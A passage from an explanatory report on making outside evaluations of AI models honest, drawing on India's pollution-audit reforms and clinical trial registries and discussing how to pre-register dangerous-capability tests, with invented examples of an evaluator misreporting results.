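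There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, when reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. The other group showed no such jump. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing. They also applied the pay formula to the first year's readings to show each auditor how it worked, so some of the improvement may have come from feedback rather than money. Auditors under the old rules reported more accurately after a recent back-check, which the researchers describe as tentative evidence that the checks had an effect of their own.

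The parts probably also depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements still has a reason to skip them.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of the experiment, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. Its list doesn't include pay for accuracy. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors, so neither officials nor auditors choose who audits whom. The experimenters belong to J-PAL, a research network, and its account, updated in 2022, doesn't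 include any measurement of whether audits across the state became more accurate. This gap is important because the original trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

India's Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) extended random assignment of auditors to the whole country. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by a project's own developer among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that auditors don't have to publish their reports and that a government official's findings override theirs. It suggests that regulators review a random subset of audits, which would restore the Gujarat reform's means of detecting false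 readings.

### How many results to re-check

Suppose an evaluator has misreported a share *p* of its results, and someone re-measures *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one misreport is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of the reported results are wrong, each check has a 90% chance of picking a correct one. The chance that ten checks all pick correct results is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of finding at least one wrong result is about 65%. Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 checks.

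| Share misreported | Chance that 10 checks find one | Chance that 22 checks find one | Checks needed for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 65% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 40% | 68% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 230 |

The total number of results hardly matters when it is large, so 22 checks work about as well on 10,000 results as on 1,000. Checks work slightly better on smaller totals. If 10 of 100 results are wrong, checking 10 different ones has a 67% chance of finding a misreport, and 20 checks are enough for a 90% chance.

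The formula assumes that the evaluator can't predict which results someone will check, and can't change any of them after finding out. It also assumes that checking a misreported result always exposes the misreport. If checks expose only half of the misreported results they examine, a 10% misreporting rate is as hard to detect as a 5% rate would be with perfect checks, and a 90% chance of catching at least one misreport takes 45 checks.

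An honest evaluator's results can fail a re-check, especially in AI evaluation, where the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If 5% of such results don't match their re-check, ten re-checks will produce at least one mismatch about 40% of the time. So a single mismatch should lead to questions rather than a penalty. Several mismatches that all favour the same side are much stronger evidence of bias.

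Random checks can easily miss an evaluator who cheats only once, on the result that matters most. Suppose Calder Labs, the invented firm from earlier, has 100 results for the model Heron and wrongly dismisses the only successful break-in as a technical fault. Ten random checks have a 10% chance of including that run. A back-checker should therefore examine every result that could change the verdict, including all excluded runs, and sample the rest at random.

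Back-checks can also deter cheating even if they would often miss it. If a result has a 20% chance of being checked, and an evaluator who misreports it keeps the gain even when caught, misreporting leaves the evaluator worse off on average once the penalty is more than five times the gain. Halving the rate of checking would double the penalty needed.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Gujarat had 42 private audit firms in the first year of the experiment, with more capacity than the reformed system could use. AI has far fewer evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, with METR employing roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the state's AI safety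 law relies on a profession that doesn't exist.

Random assignment keeps its main benefit even when the pool of evaluators is small. If three evaluators are equally qualified and developers have no say in who enters the pool, each can expect a third of the work whatever it reports. But evaluators specialise. Apollo concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a draw for a biological test might include only one suitable evaluator. A small pool also makes penalties less believable, because striking off one of three evaluators would remove a third of the capacity.

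Developers also have more control over access than the plants did. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year. Some were exempt or had closed, but the researchers found signs that, among plants under the old rules, especially dirty ones were avoiding the audits. Outside testing of AI models is mostly voluntary, so even evaluators paid by a central fund would need to stay on good terms with developers. Preventing this would require a law or contract that commits a developer to giving access before it knows which evaluator the draw will select.

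A back-check of an AI evaluation can cost much more than a second air sample, especially if the test involved human experts or very long runs. Having someone else re-mark a sample of saved transcripts is fairly cheap and would expose dishonest scoring and some dishonest exclusions. Re-running a sample of tasks costs more and requires the same version of the model, but it would also expose invented results. A full re-run by another evaluator costs the most.

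Even a perfect back-check can show only that an evaluator reported its measurements honestly. Someone else has to judge whether those were the right measurements to take. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, but in AI evaluation much of the result depends on the evaluator's choices, which a back-checker would copy. If Calder gives Heron too small a token budget, a back-checker who uses the same budget will get the same low score and confirm it.

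### Ways to appoint and pay AI evaluators

**Pooled funds** would end an evaluator's dependence on a fee from the company it tests. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from insurers, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence on how they perform. If developers run the fund, they may share an interest in reassuring reports. If a regulator or charity runs it, evaluators may learn to report what that body wants to hear, which could be that the risks are high. Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately, but mainly the risk of losses they would have to cover. A catastrophe far beyond the policy limit would cost an insurer little more than one that just reached it.

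A pool would also help because an evaluator may have too few potential clients to avoid depending on one of them. Auditing rules in other industries often treat an evaluator as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Meeting the 10% limit takes at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier AI developers. The limit would make more sense if one fund paid for all the work, though the evaluators would then depend on whoever ran the fund.

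**Assignment by a regulator** takes the choice away from the developer but lets the regulator favour lenient or severe evaluators. A random draw limits this, and outsiders could check the draw if the regulator published the list of eligible evaluators beforehand and used a public source of random numbers. Developers could reasonably object to handing an unreleased model to a firm with poor security. A fair rule would let them challenge an evaluator for a stated reason, with someone else deciding, and would require the number of successful challenges to be published so that a developer that rejected every strict evaluator would be easy to spot.

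Fees fixed in advance prevent a developer from rewarding a favourable result and stop careful evaluators from losing work to cheaper, careless ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House accord, makes the same case for protecting auditors who do the work properly. But a flat fee also rewards an evaluator for doing less, because elicitation is expensive and every token Calder doesn't buy adds to its profit. A separate computing budget, with unspent money returning to the fund, would remove that incentive. Paying for accuracy is harder, because nobody has a reference value for how dangerous a model is. Paying evaluators to agree with a back-checker could lead them to miss the same problems it misses.

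Rotating evaluators seems to be a weak safeguard by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent widespread false reporting under the old rules. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. Rotation also loses what an evaluator has learned about a client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years where that knowledge is hard to acquire. An AI evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems, so a random assignment lasting two or three years might be a sensible compromise.

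AI developers could test these options themselves. A group of them could agree to have a random half of their outside evaluations done by an assigned evaluator on a fixed fee and the other half by evaluators they choose, with the same back-checkers examining both. If the difference were as large as in Gujarat, 29% against 5%, a trial with about 40 results in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would need more results if a few evaluators produced most of them, because one evaluator's results tend to share the same faults.

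## What clinical trial registries achieved and where they failed

A back-check can test the results an evaluator reports, but it can't reveal an evaluation the evaluator never mentioned. Medicine has had this problem for decades. Trials with good results were more likely to appear in journals than trials with bad ones, which is known as publication bias. Trials also measure many things, and some authors switched outcomes by presenting one that came out well as if it had been the main question from the start.

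Outcome switching works because the more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look good by chance. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. If a trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure, but a reader who sees only the favourable outcome can't tell how many others were measured.

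### How a trial registry works

The largest trial registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US government. A trial that follows both the medical journals' rules and American law goes through five steps:

1. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor (the company, university or person responsible for the trial) enters its purpose and design. The entry names a primary outcome, which is the main measure of whether the treatment worked, and the secondary outcomes, with the time at which the researchers will measure each.
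2. The registry dates the entry and gives the trial a number.
3. The sponsor can amend the entry, but the registry keeps the earlier versions, so anyone can look up the plan as it stood before the trial began.
4. A one-year clock starts when the last patient has the final measurement of the primary outcome.
5. Before the year is over, the sponsor posts the results in a standard table, whether or not they are favourable.

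These rules arrived in stages. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, trace ClinicalTrials.gov to a 1997 law on trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before enrolment a condition of publication in its members' journals, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* Researchers need publications, which gave the editors power over them, but the rule only required researchers to register a trial's plan, not to report its results.

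A 2007 law added a duty to post results for many trials of products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, describes how competing readings of the law left its reach unclear until a detailed rule took effect in 2017. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law still doesn't cover most of them, including the earliest drug trials in people and studies that only observe patients.

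### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in journals

The FDA had a fuller record of drug trials than the journals long before 2007. A company that wants a drug approved must register with the agency every trial it intends to rely on, state its methods in advance, and later hand over the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews to find out which trial results doctors hadn't seen. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each, writing to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

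| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA judged only 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the planned primary outcome had not reached statistical significance. Nine omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

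The published articles also overstated the drugs' effects. The average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's complete data, an inflation of 32%. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether sponsors had held papers back or journals had rejected them. The problem isn't limited to antidepressants, as the review *Reporting bias in medical research* found selective reporting in 40 medical conditions.

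The FDA's complete record did little for doctors while it stayed in the agency's files. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to use paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. If an AI evaluator filed its plans and results only with a regulator, the public could have the same difficulty seeing them.

### Did registration make trials more honest?

People often cite Kaplan and Irvin's study as the most dramatic evidence that trial registration made a difference. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of these, which makes publication bias an unlikely explanation for the results. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared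 with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

Registration could explain the drop if earlier researchers had been choosing their primary outcomes after seeing the data. In support of this, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate.

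But the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so there are no unregistered later trials to compare. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Either change could have reduced the number of successes even if no one had switched outcomes in the earlier trials. Kaplan and Irvin write that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

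In this study, "registered" also means registered before publication, which is a weaker standard than the journals' rule of registration before enrolment. According to the study's list of trials, 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, when the law creating the registry passed. Many of those 12 probably enrolled patients, and perhaps collected some data, before they were registered. A more convincing study would compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments from the same years, or use a registration rule that reached different groups of researchers at different times.

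A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared 30 trials of four newer antidepressants with the original 74. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully rose from 11% to 47%. The inflation of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. But the newer drugs had smaller effects to begin with, so in relative terms the inflation fell only from about a third to about a fifth.

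The follow-up also lists each newer trial's registry number, if it had one. All 22 trials with a number were published in a journal, although one article presented two negative trials as a success. Of the eight without a number, six were never published, and all six were negative. Registration may not explain this difference, because the unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when companies were more willing to leave negative results unpublished. The comparison therefore has some of the same weakness as the one between heart trials.

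Someone searching ClinicalTrials.gov for overdue results would never have found those six trials, because nobody had entered them. The researchers knew they existed only because the FDA had a separate list. Similarly, to catch an evaluator who skips the registry, an outsider needs a second record of which studies took place, kept by somebody else.

### Comparing the plan with the report

Even when a sponsor registers a trial properly, someone has to compare the registry entry with the published article to find a switched outcome. Researchers at Oxford did this in 2015 for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and disclose any changes. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team took each trial's planned outcomes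 from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was available, from the registry's archive. One researcher compared these outcomes with the article, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague reviewed it again.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each article also added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new.

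The 87% figure overstates how many trials were seriously misleading, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count. The team didn't judge whether a change affected a trial's conclusion or why the trial's authors made it. Thirteen of the 67 trials (19%) omitted a planned primary outcome entirely, which is more worrying. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which the typical study found a discrepancy in a primary outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies examined how switching outcomes affected results and found that it favoured significant findings in half of the trials.

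The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, keeping to the factual discrepancies. The journals varied enormously in how they responded.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 (online) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

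*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, by which time many readers would have moved on.

Editors at *Annals* argued that good researchers sometimes need to change a planned outcome that turns out to be a bad choice. They were right, but CONSORT allows such changes as long as the article discloses them, and authors had disclosed only about 14% of their new outcomes. *JAMA*'s editors considered errors in registry entries mainly the responsibility of the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal*'s editors pointed out that any interested reader could compare the documents. That was true in principle, but the comparison took the Oxford team between one and seven hours per trial.

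Comparing reported outcomes with planned ones was also easy to get wrong. When the *New England Journal*'s editors disputed the findings on one hepatitis trial, they confused a measurement four weeks into treatment with one planned for four weeks after treatment ended. The Oxford team knew of two errors of its own among 756 discrepancies. In another trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, which would let an author choose the set that best matched the results.

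The editors left the job of comparing papers with their registered plans to authors, readers and registry staff, none of whom had both the time and a reason to do it. Sponsors who expect nobody to look can register a careful plan and ignore it. The registry still helped, because without its dated entries the Oxford team could not have proved that anything had changed. But somebody had to pay for the hours of reading, and journals often refused to correct the record. Language models could now probably do much of the first reading cheaply, but getting someone to act on what they find would still be harder.

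Posting results on the registry didn't solve this problem. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries for late-stage trials with the corresponding articles in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials.

### A deadline without fines

Overdue results are much easier to find than switched outcomes, because the dates and results are in fixed fields that a computer can read. DeVito and his colleagues wrote software that checks every trial on ClinicalTrials.gov. In September 2019 they found 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (64%), including 1,722 (41% of all those due) on time.

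The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial that missed the deadline. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by then, but they couldn't find a single fine. Europe had its own one-year rule, but *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that only about half of 7,274 trials had complied. European regulators didn't start enforcement measures until 2026, according to *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026).

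The latest American figures are a little better. The FDA (2026), in *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results*, reported that 29.6% of trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results. The figure for 2019 was 36%, but the two may cover different sets of trials, because the FDA didn't disclose which years it had examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out.

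In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. If a sponsor ignores a reminder, the agency can send a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and can fine a sponsor that doesn't correct the problem within 30 days. Few cases reach the later steps. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* showed no fine against any of the eight by mid-2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more notices followed in October. An advocacy group petitioned the agency to impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish the preliminary notices.

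Ten formal notices for over 3,000 flagged trials is about one notice per 300 trials. Even if every notice led to a fine, a sponsor could expect to lose by staying silent only if the fine were more than 300 times what it gained. The comparison is rough because the notices span several years and the reminders went out on one day, but no reasonable adjustment would make the threat look serious.

The FDA's commissioner blames companies that suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The 2019 data lend some support to this view. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and trials sponsored by the US government did worst, at 31%. Small sponsors, who presumably have fewer staff for paperwork, did much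 worse than large ones. Still, the antidepressant studies show that negative trials used to go unpublished far more often than positive ones, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain.

Missing results do more damage when sponsors hide only the bad ones, because the remaining evidence misleads readers. If sponsors forget good and bad results equally often, readers have less evidence, but it isn't slanted. As with mismatched back-checks, a single case proves little, but a sponsor whose overdue trials all turn out to be failures would deserve suspicion.

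The deadline had some effect even without fines. In the 2019 data, submissions rose steeply as the due date approached, which shows that many sponsors were trying to meet it. But *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research suggesting that some sponsors leave finished trials marked as "ongoing" so that results never appear to be due.

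Publicly embarrassing sponsors is easier than fining them. The Oxford group's tracker, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, names sponsors with overdue trials and calculates the fines the government could have collected. It was still running in November 2026 because, according to its front page, the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. Naming sponsors doesn't seem to have been enough, since compliance levelled off after July 2018 even though the tracker was already public.

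Sponsors report results much more reliably when they need the regulator's approval. In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked only at trials that companies had used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the 2007 law applied, sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 such trials. Afterwards they posted results for all 41, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. The share of unsuccessful trials that went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form fell from 17 of 29 to 1 of 6. Six trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but the 100% posting rate is far above the 2019 figure of 64% for all trials that were legally due to report.

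The law was the same for both groups. A likely reason for the difference is that the FDA closely watches companies seeking approval, and they can't sell their products without its consent. Journal editors had similar power in 2005, when they could refuse to publish unregistered trials. AI evaluators usually need neither a licence nor a journal to publish a report, so a registry of evaluations would need funders, regulators or customers who refuse to rely on unregistered ones.

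## Pre-registering a dangerous-capability evaluation

AI evaluators can already register their plans in repositories such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted, which record the date of each plan. How much readers learn from comparing a plan with the report depends on what the plan includes.

### What the plan must fix

Suppose Calder Labs, the invented firm testing the invented model Heron, registers a plan "to assess Heron's ability to break into company networks". Almost anything Calder did afterwards would fit that plan. A plan that outsiders could check would specify at least nine things. The example entries below use made-up numbers.

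| Item | What Calder might register | What this makes harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and access | The release version of Heron, with its safety filters off | Testing a weaker version |
| Tasks | 40 break-in tasks, none of them used for tuning | Dropping tasks on which Heron did well |
| Elicitation budget | 200 staff hours of tuning, then 100 million tokens per attempt | Stopping early |
| Human baseline | 12 professional security testers, two days each | Picking a convenient comparison later |
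| Scoring rule | Full control of the target counts as success, with no partial credit | Marking more harshly or generously |
| Number of runs | 10 per task | Adding runs until the average looks right |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which Calder's own servers crashed | Dismissing successes as faults |
| Threshold | Success in at least 20% of runs | Moving the line |
| Consequences | What Calder will report, and what the developer will do, above and below the threshold | Explaining away the result |

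The model version can be hard to specify because an evaluator may have to write the plan before the final version exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a template for studies that use language models to analyse data. Researchers who follow it register a rule for deciding which future model qualifies, worded precisely enough for a third party to apply. They also register what counts as an invalid output, how many times to retry one, and how many would make the results unusable. In their own study, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah retried each invalid output once and discarded a model's results if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

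The plan should also state what kind of claim the test will support. OpenAI distinguishes between tests of what a model can do at its best, comparisons between models, and tests of safeguards. If Calder gives Heron and a rival model the same tools and budget, it can compare them fairly, but Heron might do better with tools built for it. Unless Calder states the claim beforehand, it could run the comparison and then present Heron's low score as the limit of Heron's ability.

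Calder can commit to reporting a result in certain words, but only Heron's developer can commit to delaying a release, so a full plan also needs a statement from the developer. Calder can register its own next steps. AISI has described a system in which worrying results on quick automated tests trigger slower manual testing, and worrying results from the manual testing trigger expert attacks on the model that can take several weeks. Registering a rule like this would make it harder for an evaluator to ignore an awkward early result.

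### Eight ways to score one model

Scoring shows why a plan needs so much detail. Calder could count partial break-ins or only complete ones. It could use Heron's average over several attempts or its best attempt, and it could include or leave out runs in which Heron refused to try. Each option is defensible, and together the three choices give eight ways to score the same runs.

Suppose Heron is harmless, but each of the eight ways of scoring it has a 10% chance of putting it over the threshold by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. An evaluator who wanted to raise an alarm could try all eight and report only one that crossed.

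An evaluator can use the same freedom to hide a real danger. Suppose Heron is dangerous, and each of the eight ways of scoring it has an independent 80% chance of putting it over the threshold. The chance that all eight do so is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so an evaluator who wanted to reassure people could find at least one score below the threshold about 83% of the time.

| Ways of scoring available | Harmless model: at least one score crosses | Dangerous model: at least one score stays below |
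| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 8 | 57% | 83% |

Scores based on the same runs tend to agree, so choosing among them matters less than these figures suggest. If all eight scores always agreed, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 10%. But an evaluator who can also choose the tasks, budget and exclusions after seeing the results has far more than eight options.

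Registering one scoring method prevents the evaluator from choosing among methods later, but the registered method might be a poor one. Calder could instead register all eight methods and a rule for combining them. If the rule classified a model as dangerous when three or more methods put it over the threshold, it would misclassify a harmless model about 4% of the time and a dangerous one about 0.1% of the time. These figures also assume that the methods' errors are independent, so the rule would do less well in practice, but it would still depend less on any one method.

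### PREP-Eval's six phases

A detailed procedure for writing and registering a plan comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol modelled on a widely used guide to data-mining projects. It has six phases:

1. The evaluators state why they are running the evaluation, what they will test, what resources they have and what would count as success.
2. They compare the available methods, choose one, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
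3. They write a project plan and, at step 3.2, submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository.
4. They set up the experiment, run pilots if they need to, and collect and clean the data.
5. They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. They draw conclusions and review the process. At step 6.4 they file a final report that explains any departures from the registered plan.

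Each phase has task lists. One includes considering whether evaluators' expectations about the outcome could bias the design, and another includes a warning against choosing a method just because it is popular.

The registration at step 3.2 can be public or private. Anyone can comment on a public plan before the test and compare it with the report afterwards. Evaluators share a private plan only with selected recipients, such as a secure third party or a review board. They can leave sensitive details out of either kind of plan. Carro and colleagues don't settle who should receive and manage the registrations, which is a serious gap for private ones. If Calder kept its plan on its own server, only Calder could compare it with the report.

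The protocol also allows more changes after registration than a sceptical outsider would want. Evaluators run pilots in phase 4 and can adjust the plan in response. In phase 5 they look through the data before the main analysis, and may then revise the analysis and set criteria for excluding data. They have to document these changes, so readers would know that Calder had added an exclusion rule late. But when it added the rule, Calder would already know which exclusions gave the result it wanted. For dangerous-capability evaluations, it would be safer to run pilots before registration, on an older model or on tasks that don't count, and to fix the exclusion rules at step 3.2.

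Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six examples, five based on existing studies and one hypothetical. One example is a search for prompts that made GPT-3 produce falsehoods. The examples show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but they don't test whether it makes evaluators more honest. The protocol also doesn't cover how to use the results to decide whether to release a model, so evaluators would have to add the last row of Calder's table themselves.

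### AISI's plans and the STREAM checklist

In 2024, AISI described how it uses pre-registration. Before setting up a new model for testing, it documents, reviews and approves the experiments and a draft of the report. The plan covers the risk being studied, the tasks, the baselines, the scoring, the analysis and the headline statements AISI expects to make.

Drafting headlines early protects against exaggerated wording if the draft has a version for each possible outcome. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, fixed three things before its test data were scored: each main claim, the size of result that would support it, and replacement wording in case it failed. Three claims failed, and the paper reports them as failures.

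AISI's plan includes guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts, tools and settings, which staff work out once they have the model. The plan's stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, reduce the work during a hurried testing period and leave time for review. An internal plan can achieve all of these, but outsiders still have to take AISI's word that the plan existed and that staff followed it. AISI could easily fix this by depositing each approved plan in a public repository, sealed if necessary.

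Pre-registration also appears in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests of their models. Much of its checklist overlaps with what a good plan contains, such as the exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods, grading and number of runs. It also covers how long reviewers had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

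Two items on the STREAM checklist concern decision rules. For one, developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. For the other, they state what would prove the report's conclusions wrong and whether the evaluators had pre-registered those conditions. A developer could apparently satisfy the second item by answering that they hadn't, so STREAM makes a missing plan visible without requiring one. That might be enough to change some behaviour, because developers may not want to write "not pre-registered" in report after report, like the advisers who turned down conflicts rather than disclose them. OpenAI's 2026 list of what outside evaluators should report has no such item.

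### Registered plans compared with reports

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a pre-registered trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Outsiders can check even the random assignment, because the team used random numbers from a public source and read them at times it had registered beforehand.

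The team registered the trial before the participants began and a detailed statistical plan later, before the analysts learned who had used AI (unblinding). The report describes several changes along the way.

| Part of the trial | Original plan | Final version | Time of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main outcome | Completing all three core tasks | Same | None |
| Statistical test | A test that needs a fair number of successes | A test that works with very few | Before unblinding |
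| Success in the virus task | 100 billion genome copies per millilitre | 20 billion | After the tasks ended, before unblinding |
| DNA yield in the cloning task | 5 micrograms | 1 microgram | Before the first sample |
| Entry to later tasks | Pass a strict pipetting test | Pass an easier one, or keep trying for ten days | Day 2 |
| Estimate pooled across tasks | None | Added and labelled post hoc | After the main analysis was planned |

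The five-fold cut in the virus threshold deserves the most scrutiny, because the team made it after the participants had finished. The team explained that participants had received too little DNA to reach the original level, and set the new one according to what its own staff could achieve. The people analysing the data didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they would have struggled to pick a figure that favoured one group. AI evaluators could copy this safeguard by giving decisions about exclusions and late changes to someone who doesn't know which choice would make the model look dangerous.

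Fixing the main outcome in advance probably mattered more. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Someone who wanted an alarming headline could have emphasised the cell culture task. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded at that task, a difference that would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues reported both results, and readers can see from the plan which question the trial was meant to answer. This is especially useful because the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication.

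*IatroBench* (2026), a registered test of what language models leave out of medical answers, includes a table that compares the planned analyses with the ones the researchers ran. The researchers scored empty answers from GPT-5.2 as harmful omissions, although the registered plan was to exclude them. Either rule is defensible, since an empty answer leaves out everything but might also be a technical fault. The table also shows that under the registered rules, five of the six models had significant omissions and GPT-5.2 fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). Readers can therefore see how much the result for GPT-5.2 depends on the researchers' choices.

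The same table lists a check that the researchers planned but never ran, which would have compared an automated scorer with physicians. Such a table saves readers the hours of comparison that the Oxford team had to spend on each medical trial. But an evaluator who wanted to hide a change would leave it out, so readers also need the original plan, which Hong and colleagues put online.

### Adapting to the model without rewriting the plan

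Many evaluators would object that elicitation has to adapt to the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the software around it condensed its earlier work, which kept the relevant details available during long tasks. An evaluator who had registered simpler software would have had to depart from the plan or understate the model's ability.

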